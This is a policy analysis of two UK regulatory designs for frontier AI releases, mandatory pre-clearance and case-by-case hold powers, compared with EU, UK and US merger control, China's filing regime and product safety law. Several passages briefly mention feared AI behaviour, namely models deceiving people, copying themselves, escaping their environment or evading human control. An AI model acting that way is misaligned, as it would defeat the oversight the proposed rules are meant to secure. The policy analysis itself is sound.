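# Mandatory pre-clearance or case-by-case hold powers for frontier AI releases in the UK

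## What are the two designs, and where does Britain stand now?

A government can try to keep dangerous AI models from the public in two ways. Under pre-clearance, developers cannot launch any of the most capable models until a regulator has approved it. Under a hold power, developers can launch when they choose, but a regulator can stop a particular launch. Both designs have long histories outside AI. In Britain, a company needs approval before it sells a new medicine, while most consumer goods go on sale without approval and the authorities step in when one proves dangerous. The United Kingdom has neither design for AI. As of December 2026, it has no general law on the most capable models, and a government institute tests them only when developers agree.

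### What the rules would apply to

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The British government used much the same definition for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in 2023. This definition is a problem for legislators because the highest level of capability keeps rising, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. A statute needs a test that a developer can apply to its own model on a given day. That test, called the coverage threshold, might be based on the computing power used in training, measured capability or the developer's revenue. A model that meets the threshold is a covered model.

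A release is the point at which people outside the developer can use the model. Most often the developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so it can switch the model off later. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download, and no order can bring the copies back. A developer may also supply a model only to a few chosen customers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the American developer Anthropic announced its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, it described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". A British statute would have to settle whether such limited supply counts as a release. If it does not, a developer could put a model to wide commercial use without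 formally launching it.

### What happens when the regulator is silent

Under pre-clearance, nobody may release a covered model until the regulator has cleared it. Lawyers call such a regime suspensive because the bar applies automatically, without an order from officials. A hold power lets a developer release a covered model unless the regulator has ordered it to wait or stop. Legislators would probably add a duty to notify the regulator of planned releases, since officials need to know about a release beforehand to hold it. This duty need not itself delay a release.

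Whenever officials reach a decision in time, the two designs produce the same result. They part only where there is no decision.

| Regulator's position on the planned launch date | Pre-clearance | Hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Content with the model | Launch | Launch |
| Opposed to the model | No launch | No launch |
| No decision | No launch | Launch |

The bottom row covers more than idleness. Officials may be short of staff, still waiting for documents, or unaware that the model exists. They may also have tested it thoroughly and still be unable to tell whether it is safe, which could prove common. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests frontier models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could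 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a competent regulator often ends its work unsure, the default will determine the outcome in many of the hardest cases.

Drafting can narrow the difference between the two designs. A pre-clearance statute may provide for deemed clearance, which treats a model as cleared if the regulator has not decided by a deadline. The regulator's silence then delays the launch by some weeks but does not prevent it. Conversely, a hold that lasts until officials are satisfied means the held model needs their approval to launch, as every model would under pre-clearance. Two bills are therefore better compared by what a developer may lawfully do the day after the deadline than by their labels.

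### One model, two routes

Suppose a Californian company finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March and wants to release it to British customers on 1 May. It spends March on its own safety tests, and its engineers already use Heron in their daily work. Neither design, in its basic form, covers that internal use. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats it as a separate problem and gives controls on internal deployment, training and containment their own heading.

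Under pre-clearance, the company must act first by filing an application with its test results and an account of its safeguards, and most likely by giving officials access to Heron itself. The company holds nearly all the relevant information, but it has a strong reason to share it because Heron earns nothing in Britain until the regulator is satisfied. The company must show that Heron is safe enough. If officials find its answers inadequate on 30 April, they can ask for more and let 1 May pass. If the application drags on, the company's remedy is to press the regulator, or a court, for a decision.

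Under a hold power, the company sends a notice on 1 April. Officials then have thirty days to decide whether to call in Heron (select it for review), gather evidence, and issue an order with reasons that would survive a court challenge. The company knows as much as it did under pre-clearance, but it now has a reason to withhold information, because a candid file may give officials the grounds they need for an order. The regulator therefore needs a legal power to demand documents and access, or it will have to judge Heron from outside the company. If the regulator does nothing, Heron launches on 1 May. If officials learn something alarming the next day, they can still order the company to cut off British users, unless it has published the weights.

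A letter of 4 December 2026 suggests how much outside scrutiny depends on the developer's willingness to share information. The American nonprofit METR had examined Anthropic's internal data to see how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic had removed parts of METR's report as confidential. The Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined to supply the full text, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". The committee had no power to block a launch in response. A regulator whose clearance Anthropic needed could have done so, but one with a hold power and no right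 to see documents would have been little better placed than the committee.

In both versions of the Heron story, the party that loses if the regulator does nothing is also the party that has to make its case. The two usually go together, but Parliament could separate them. It could bar every launch until the regulator clears it, yet require the regulator to clear any model that it cannot show to be dangerous. Or it could let officials impose a hold on reasonable suspicion and leave the developer to dispel that suspicion.

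### What the two designs are not

Pre-clearance applies to each model, whoever made it, whereas licensing applies to the company. A licensing authority examines a firm's security, management and competence, and a licensed firm may then launch one model after another. A duty to publish a safety plan is lighter than either. The developer writes down how it will test its models and what results would make it stop, and officials may punish it for ignoring the plan, but nobody outside the company decides whether a model can launch. Liability applies after a model has done harm, when courts can order the developer to pay for it. The prospect of paying may make developers careful beforehand, but it is a weaker check on harms so large that the company could never cover them.

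Compulsory testing is the policy most similar to pre-clearance and causes the most confusion. A statute could require developers to give every covered model to government testers before launch, yet still allow the launch whatever the testers found. *Guardrails for growth* treats testing and the power to block a launch separately. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, each with its own recommendations, including the lack of statutory access to models, the absence of safety evidence before release, the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment, and inadequate liability. If Parliament closed only the first two of these, officials could learn that a model was dangerous but have no power to stop its release.

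Much of the vocabulary comes from merger control, the system by which competition authorities review company takeovers, and the word "standstill" can refer to either design. In merger law, a "standstill obligation" automatically bars companies from completing a deal before the authority has cleared it, which is the defining feature of pre-clearance. In discussion of AI, a "standstill power" is a regulator's discretion to order that a particular release wait, which belongs to the case-by-case design. Two people could therefore agree that Britain needs a standstill for frontier AI but want different laws. Calling the discretionary order a "hold" avoids this confusion.

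### Testing by invitation

Britain's present arrangements grew out of a "pro-innovation" strategy that ministers had settled on by 2022, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Under this strategy, existing regulators governed the uses of AI with a light touch, rather than the technology itself. ChatGPT's release late that year raised doubts about whether this was enough. The government responded in 2023 with a summit and a testing institute but, unlike the European Union, did not regulate how companies develop frontier models.

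That institute is AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its main job is to test new types of model for harmful capabilities before and after release, according to Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The minister for AI said in a speech that it has over a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before deployment, and report that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect.

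AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill. The Commons committee says that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. As under the hold regime in the table above, a company in Britain can launch a model if the government says nothing. But Britain has no hold power, so the company can also launch if AISI objects.

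Doubts about access to models are nearly as old as the institute. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was already "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to access unreleased models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An official's explanation, which Stan quotes from Politico, began "Because they're American companies".

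In October the US government reversed its position, and developers could again give Britain early access to their models without displeasing the Trump administration, according to the Reuters story carried as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not require them to give access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request to the restoration of access. The interruption was short, but it showed that British testing also depends on foreign governments. Even a developer that wants AISI to test its model may hold back if its own government asks it to, and American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading models.

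### The plan that lapsed

Labour came to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. Keir Starmer's government then told MPs that it would shortly consult on legislation and would give the institute a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* summarises press reports from the time, which described a bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. By March 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was warning that ministers might set the bill aside to stay aligned with Washington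 (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the Starmer government had been working on compulsory testing of models before launch, but that the work had lapsed that year. No bill appeared. Compulsory testing would have ended AISI's reliance on invitations from developers. It would have amounted to pre-clearance only if developers had to wait for a favourable result before launching.

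Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has not revived the plan. Narayan, his AI minister, said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to lawyers, one of whom thought the minister was overstating it, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material generally risks a civil suit rather than prosecution. The argument also has a larger gap, because it concerns models that companies might train in Britain, while most of the models that British people use come from abroad.

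Days later Narayan sounded more open to legislation, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary." Burnham has turned to diplomacy and wants a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. Khan (2026) observed in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that he has also set out four principles for AI, including independent verification, without committing to new laws. In December his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed its own law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

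The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October that they had not used this power. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposes further protections. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it would examine these protections.

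## How does a rule of no release without clearance work?

Merger control is a good place to study pre-clearance because its drafters had to decide what companies must file, how long officials may take, and what happens if officials miss the deadline. Under the EU Merger Regulation (No 139/2004; Official Journal of the European Union, 2004), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, reviews mergers and takeovers between companies with large turnovers in Europe. Most of the steps have a counterpart in the release of an AI model, though some are poorly suited to it.

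### The filing and the bar

Companies must notify the Commission after signing a deal or announcing a bid, and before carrying it out. They may file earlier if they can show that they seriously intend to go ahead. The Commission's review period starts only once it has complete information, and it can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer. It can also demand documents, enter business premises and copy records.

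If Parliament imposed the same duty on the developer of Heron, the imaginary Californian model, it would be harder to tell when the file was complete. Accounts, contracts and market data mostly exist before anyone plans a merger, but officials can always devise another test for a model. Unless the statute listed the required evaluations, the regulator could postpone the start of the review period indefinitely by asking for more.

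Article 7 automatically bars companies from completing a deal before clearance, with two exceptions. In a public bid, the buyer may acquire the shares if it notifies the deal promptly and does not vote them. The Commission can also lift the bar for a particular deal on request. It weighs the harm that waiting would do to the companies or to others against the threat to competition, and it may attach conditions.

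An AI statute would probably need a similar power to lift the ban on release. If Heron were good at finding flaws in hospital software, its developer might ask to give it to hospital security teams immediately while the general release stayed on hold. In a rough parallel to the rule on public bids, the developer could also install Heron on British servers as long as no customer could use it.

### What counts as acting too soon

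Companies rarely breach the bar by openly completing a merger before clearance. The harder cases concern what a buyer may do while it waits. The best known involves Altice, a cable and telecoms group that agreed in December 2014 to buy PT Portugal. Altice notified the deal to the Commission in February 2015, and the Commission conditionally approved it that April, according to Bird & Bird's *Another milestone judgment in EU merger control*. The Commission later found that Altice had partly carried out the purchase before approval.

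The evidence came largely from the purchase agreement. Reuters reported in 2018 that some provisions gave Altice veto rights over PT Portugal before clearance, and LexBlog notes that one obligation applied to a broad range of contracts above €1 million. Altice also received sensitive information about PT Portugal and in some instances exercised decisive influence over it, according to JD Supra. The EU's General Court confirmed that even the possibility of exercising such influence may be a breach, according to Cuatrecasas' *The General Court of the European Union upholds the fine* (2021).

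In April 2018 the Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for failing to notify a merger in time and the same amount for breaking the bar on implementing it before clearance. The General Court cut the first fine by €6.22 million in 2021, according to IEU Monitoring's *The General Court dismisses Altice Europe’s action against the Commission decision* (2021). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, removed another €3.1 million in November 2023 but confirmed that the Commission could impose both fines, according to Engel, Kuhn and Liu's *Gun-Jumping in M&A* (2023). The fines still totalled about €115 million.

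Competition Policy International reported that the fines did not affect the approval of the deal. The Commission fined Altice for acting early and did not have to show that the purchase was harmful. A British regulator with the same power could fine a developer for releasing Heron without clearance even if Heron turned out to be harmless. This matters because the regulator might need months to establish whether a model is dangerous, while the date of release is usually easy to prove.

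Under the Altice approach, an AI model would count as released once anyone outside the developer could use it, even before the official launch. Early previews for favoured customers would count. Giving a business partner the passwords might also count, on the General Court's reasoning, even if the partner never logged in. Parliament would have to decide whether it wanted a rule this strict, since developers often rely on outside testers to find faults before launch. An exemption for testing would be sensible, but it would give companies a reason to classify their first customers as testers.

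The case also shows weaknesses in enforcement. The Commission first learned of the possible breach from the press. It imposed the fines three years after clearing the deal, and the litigation ended almost nine years after Altice signed the agreement. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, so fines this slow would deter only companies that plan years ahead.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for closing a merger before clearance, and can add daily penalties until the company complies with certain orders. It can also order companies to undo a merger that it has prohibited. The merger's legal validity depends on clearance too, so a buyer that closes early cannot be sure that it owns what it has paid for. (Britain's National Security and Investment Act makes some unapproved takeovers void.) This doubt deters buyers, banks and lawyers without any action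 by officials. An unlawfully released AI model, however, works just as well as a lawful one, so the regulator would have to enforce the rule itself.

### The deadline

The Commission reviews a merger in two phases. In the first, officials ask whether the merger raises "serious doubts". If it does, they open the second phase and ask whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition.

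| Phase | Normal limit | Longest limit | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 working days | 35 working days | Clear, clear with conditions, or open the second phase |
| Second | 90 working days | 125 working days | Clear, clear with conditions, or prohibit |

The first phase lengthens to 35 days if the companies offer changes to the deal or a member state asks to take over the case. The second gains 15 days if the companies offer changes late in the phase, and up to 20 more at their request or with their agreement. The Commission cannot extend either phase because it is busy. It can suspend the deadline only when a company's conduct has forced it to issue a formal demand for information or order an inspection. Without a suspension, a review can take at most 160 working days, or 32 weeks.

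The regulation also provides for deemed clearance. If the Commission receives a complete file and makes no decision, the merger stays blocked for 25 working days and is then deemed cleared under Article 10(6). The same rule applies at the end of the second phase.

On this timetable, officials who received a complete file on Heron on 1 March would have until early April to clear it or open a second phase. If they opened one, they would have until about early August to decide. Heron would then miss its planned 1 May launch by three months, and would launch anyway if officials had still not decided. The developer would know the latest date it could expect an answer, and the public would be protected for a few months from a model that nobody had managed to assess.

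A regulator that dislikes this outcome can refuse clearance just before the deadline, but whether the refusal is lawful depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under the EU regulation, the Commission must prohibit a merger that would significantly impede competition and approve any other. To prohibit a merger, it has to find that the harm is likely. The companies do not have to prove that their merger is harmless, and a combined market share of 25% or less is an indication that it is. EU law therefore bars mergers automatically until they are cleared, but puts most of the burden of proof on the regulator.

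If Parliament copied this combination for AI, inconclusive tests would lead to a release, whereas they would lead to a refusal if the developer had to show that its model was safe enough. A bill that barred every launch until clearance could therefore still let through most of the models that officials were unsure about.

The Commission often has a third choice, which is to approve a modified deal. Companies might offer to sell one of their businesses, for example, and the Commission attaches conditions and obligations to make sure they do. The authorisation lapses if they break a condition, and the Commission can revoke it if they break an obligation. An AI regulator could use both. It might clear Heron on condition that the company never publishes the weights, and oblige it to report serious misuse within two days. Other terms could limit the first release to a few customers, or require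 identity checks before anyone uses the model for advanced biology.

The Commission can withdraw its approval of a merger if the approval rested on false information for which a company was responsible, or if a company breached an obligation. New evidence that the merger is harmful is not a ground for withdrawal. The same limit would be a serious gap for AI models, because users often discover abilities and weaknesses that pre-release tests missed. A regulator that cleared Heron in April on honest evidence would need a separate power to act on what it learned in June.

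### A waiting period instead of a permission

American merger law has no such gap, because American officials never give a binding approval. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (U.S. Code, 2017), both companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, unless the agencies end the wait early. If the agencies request more information before the period expires, the wait can last up to 30 days after the companies supply it. Only a federal court can extend it further. Applied Antitrust (2025), a set of American teaching materials, puts the usual wait at 30 days for a preliminary review and several months for an in-depth one.

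When the waiting period ends, the companies may complete the merger, and officials who still object must sue and ask a judge for an injunction. The act lets an agency challenge a merger later even if it let the waiting period run out. The penalty for completing a merger early was up to $10,000 a day in the 2017 text of the act, and officials have since adjusted that figure for inflation. In Europe, the Commission can prohibit a merger by its own decision, and companies that disagree have to go to court.

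Applied to AI, this would mean pre-clearance for a month or more, after which the hold power would belong to the courts. Officials would have a guaranteed period in which to test Heron. If they found something alarming, they would have to persuade a judge to hold the release, perhaps within days, using evaluations that experts dispute. This would protect developers well against an overcautious regulator but protect the public less well against a dangerous model, particularly one with open weights.

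### China's filing system

China already runs a permission-first regime for AI, although its law does not plainly describe one. Under measures issued in July 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under rules from 2022. The 2022 rules gave companies ten working days after launch to file, so on paper the system requires registration rather than prior permission.

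The practice is stricter, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company first completes the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it then goes through a second, much harder filing. It submits a report on its own security assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. It also creates accounts for the authorities to test the model before launch. If the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

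Scholars have disagreed about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan concluded that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since officials who test a model before launch and can keep it offline have powers beyond registration. The lawyers also warned that procedures varied and kept changing, so the details may have changed since 2024.

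No company formally fails, because one that does not pass can keep revising its model. Bit Wise mentions no deemed clearance, in which the regulator's silence past a deadline would count as consent. Some companies may spend a long time revising and resubmitting, but nobody outside the government can say how many, because the authorities publish only the successful filings.

China's regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024. The total reached 748 services by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, with 133 services added in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is about 50 new services a month over the first ten months of 2026. Another 955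 applications that use an already filed model went through a lighter registration with local offices. The notice does not give waiting times.

These numbers are good evidence that a government can require permission for AI services without halting its industry. They are weaker evidence about safety, because China's 2024 draft national standard focused on content, especially politically sensitive content. The draft listed 31 risks and called for a bank of 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate above 95% on the questions a model should not answer, according to Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for a 97% refusal rate, because provincial officials often demanded more than the standard did.

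A refusal rate is easy to score, which helps explain how officials process so many filings. But the draft did not require developers to try to trick a model into misbehaving. It also dropped an earlier technical document's instruction to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological weapons. The South China Morning Post reported only in July 2026 that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models (Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

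China's permission requirement has also produced little public evidence of safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Some of these releases predate the filing rules, and companies may have tested models privately, but outsiders cannot check how reliable the regulator's approval is. If Parliament wanted outsiders to be able to check approvals in Britain, a pre-clearance law would need its own duty to publish safety results.

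China has recently begun to treat releasing a model differently from providing access to it as a service. In October 2026, an account affiliated with state media said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Days earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. China's aim is to control technology rather than protect public safety, but a British statute could make the same distinction and require stricter review for models that the developer could not withdraw.

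### Proposals for frontier AI

Western advocates of prior permission worry about much larger dangers than the Chinese standard covers. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person American company, delivered a $250,000 report commissioned by the US State Department. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Gladstone wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Above a lower threshold, developers would need a new agency's permission both to train and to deploy a model. Gladstone also wanted the government to urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights.

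Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and employees of AI companies for the report. They feared that people would use advanced models for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and that developers might lose control of the models. In their view, competition made both dangers worse, because the first company to build human-level AI could expect most of the profits and so had a strong incentive to put speed before safety. A permission rule weakens that incentive, because a company that spends another month on testing loses less if its rivals also need clearance to launch.

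Edouard Harris makes a separate argument about open weights. Once users have a model's weights, they can cheaply remove its safeguards, so a model that looks safe on release may become dangerous later. In that situation, Harris said, "all you can do is just take the damage". The EU gives a similar reason for its automatic bar on mergers, which is meant to prevent "potentially irreparable" harm to markets.

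Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the United States was extremely unlikely to ban training above a threshold. He also asked whether a ban on open weights would make open-source developers move to Europe. This worry is greater for Britain, which imports most of its models, because a British ban would not stop anyone from publishing weights abroad or British users from downloading them. Gladstone conceded that better algorithms might eventually let developers build dangerous models with too little computing power for such controls to be practical.

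*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a fuller scheme for the United States, with three licences. A developer would need the first to train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and would have to present plans for managing the model's risks, including how to shut it down. Large data centres would need the second, so that nobody could use them for unlicensed training. The third, an application licence, is the closest to pre-clearance as defined here. Companies building on a licensed model would have to declare what they would use it for, and approval would be automatic if the submission was substantially similar to an existing licence and added no significant capability.

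The group's central reason is the risk of human extinction, which it says many industry leaders acknowledge. It wants the regulator involved before, during and after development because some of the dangers it lists, such as a model escaping its environment or improving other AI systems, could arise before any release. The application licence is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for one narrow use.

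ControlAI would also place the burden of proof on the developer, who would need a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe. If tests were inconclusive, the developer would not get a licence. But if nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for the most capable models, this rule would effectively ban them for now. ControlAI might well accept that, since it wants to prohibit superintelligent AI. A government that hoped to keep receiving new models would have to set a lower standard of proof.

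### Where the comparison with mergers breaks down

A clearance rule has to define which changes to a model require new clearance. A merger closes once, but a developer may change a model every few weeks through further training, new safety filters or connections to other software, and any of these can alter what the model can do. If clearance covered only the exact version that officials tested, the developer would have to file again for minor corrections. If it covered every version sold under the same name, the developer could obtain clearance for a weak version and then strengthen it.

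Neither China nor ControlAI has a complete answer to which model updates should need new clearance. The Chinese draft standard required a new assessment after important updates but gave little guidance on which ones were important. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration recorded a change to just one existing filing, out of more than 1,200 services. Companies very probably updated many more models, so most updates seem to go ahead without an amended filing. ControlAI's automatic approval for similar models is sensible in principle, but someone has to establish that the new version has no significant new capability, which could require many of the tests that automatic approval is supposed to avoid.

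Merger officials also have clearer criteria to apply. The EU regulation requires them to consider the companies' market position, customers' alternatives and the barriers to new competitors. Economists argue about how to apply these criteria, but a company's lawyers can usually make a reasonable guess at the outcome. There is no comparable measure of a model's ability to help with a biological attack or evade human control, so a developer could file in good faith without knowing what result would be good enough.

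Outside opinions are also harder to get on an unreleased model than on a merger. The Commission can hear from rivals, customers and employees of the merging companies, and it has extra time to ask market participants whether a proposed remedy would work. Hardly anyone outside the developer has used an unreleased model, so the regulator would need to arrange for independent experts to test it or rely on its own staff and the company's account.

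In one respect, though, the case for an automatic bar is stronger for some models than for mergers. Nobody can recall published weights, but the Commission can order merged companies to separate, even if that is slow and expensive. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than any merged business could split, although harm may occur first. A rule that barred both kinds of release for the same length of time would therefore be hard to justify by analogy with merger law.

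## How does a case-by-case power to hold a release work?

The European Commission bars large mergers until it clears them, but British law lets companies complete a merger unless the authorities step in. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, companies do not have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose staff look for deals in the press and hear complaints from rivals and customers. If the CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect that a merger falls within its remit, it can order the companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates, even after the deal has closed. It generally has four months from completion, or from the day the deal became public if that was later, to send the merger for an in-depth review. Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, in May 2020 without seeking approval. The CMA froze the integration in June, fined Facebook £50.5 million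 in 2021 for breaching the freeze, and made it sell Giphy, which it did in 2023.

A hold power over AI models would follow the same pattern. Besides letting a regulator stop dangerous releases, the statute has to set out how officials learn of a release, what they must show, who makes the order, what the order forbids, when it ends and how the developer can challenge it.

Existing laws differ on these questions. In Great Britain, trading standards officers can suspend the sale of consumer goods under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, can temporarily ban a product under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a power over general-purpose AI models, which it has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026.

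| Power | Who acts | What they need | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to keep merging businesses apart | CMA | Reasonable grounds to suspect a merger it can review | Until the review ends |
| Suspension notice for consumer goods | Trading standards or a minister | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of safety rules | As long as safety checks need |
| Temporary ban on a financial product | FCA | A judgement that the ban is necessary or expedient for its objectives | 12 months at most |
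| Restriction or withdrawal of an AI model | European Commission | A judgement that the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit |

### Finding out in time

The CMA can manage without a notification duty because large mergers are hard to hide. Companies tell their shareholders, journalists report the deal and rivals complain about it. If the CMA still finds out late, it can separate the businesses, as it did with Meta and Giphy. An unreleased AI model is much easier to keep quiet, since only the developer's staff and a few testers may know what it can do, and the public may first learn of it at launch. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, officials who find out late lose some days or weeks of protection, but an order to hold an open-weight release is useless even an hour after publication.

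Without a legal duty to notify, officials would depend on others to alert them. An employee might tip them off, although the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak whistleblower protection among the gaps in British arrangements. A journalist might obtain the launch plans. Or the developer might volunteer the information, which is how Britain gets most of it now. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to keep early access for AISI. The effort included a royal gathering of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. It succeeded, and by that date AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

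A hold power could discourage developers from voluntarily sharing their models early, because what they share might be used as evidence for an order, while a developer that shared nothing could probably launch without interference. The regulator would then see models from most of the careful companies but miss those from the companies it had more reason to worry about. A notification duty removes the advantage of not sharing by requiring every developer of a covered model to notify the regulator.

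The existing notification duties come at the wrong time for a hold. Under the product safety regulations, a company must tell the authorities at once if it learns that goods it has sold are unsafe, but by then customers already have them. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This notification can alert officials months before launch, but it does not give them the launch date.

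A British statute could require two notices. The developer of Heron would send the first when training crossed the coverage threshold and the second a fixed number of days before release. AISI could recruit specialists and prepare its tests between the two. A separate fine for missing either notice would be sensible, since officials could prove the breach without proving anything about the model.

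### Suspicion or proof

Product safety law sets different tests for a pause and for a lasting removal. Officers may suspend the sale of a product if they have reasonable grounds for suspecting that it breaches the safety rules. They may order its withdrawal from the market only if they have reasonable grounds for believing that it is dangerous. A scorched phone charger might justify a suspension straight away, but officers would probably want a laboratory report before ordering a withdrawal.

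The difference between suspicion and belief would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose that on 25 April, six days before launch, AISI finds that Heron can carry out most of an attack on a simulated hospital network. The testers do not yet know whether the model's safeguards would stop an ordinary customer from getting the same help, so they have good grounds to suspect that the product is dangerous but not to firmly believe it. Officials could hold Heron while they tested the safeguards if the statute required only suspicion, but if it required belief, Heron would launch as planned.

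Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 sets different standards of evidence for its two steps. A minister can call in a takeover on reasonable suspicion, but must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that there is a risk to national security before making a final order. This seems a better model for AI than a single test, because a minister could easily obtain a short pause but would need much stronger evidence for a long ban.

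It is harder to say what officials should have to suspect before holding a release. A suspension notice works because officers can point to an existing rule that the product may have broken. Consumer goods must be safe, meaning that in normal use they present no risk or only a minimal and acceptable one. British law has no comparable standard for frontier models, and the Commons committee put the missing definitions of harm and acceptable risk first in its list of gaps. If Parliament created a hold power without defining the danger, officials would have to invent a standard for each order, and developers would contest each one.

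Ministers could not extend the suspension notice to models such as Heron through regulations under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025. The act lets them write new product rules, but it defines a product as a tangible item. New rules could cover a domestic robot containing a language model, but not a model that customers reach through a website. The act left the 2005 regulations, including the suspension notice, in place until ministers write new rules.

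The FCA has more freedom. It can impose a ban that is necessary or expedient to advance an objective such as protecting consumers, without finding that a particular firm has broken a rule. A similarly broad test for AI would let officials act on dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. It would also let them hold a model for reasons that had little to do with safety, such as concern about jobs, unless the statute gave the regulator narrow objectives.

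### Who makes the order

The Commons committee says that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". On that view, a minister should make the order or at least answer for it. A minister would be under more diplomatic pressure than an independent regulator when deciding whether to hold the release of an American model, because the government also wants trade and intelligence from Washington. But voters could not remove the regulator for getting a decision badly wrong.

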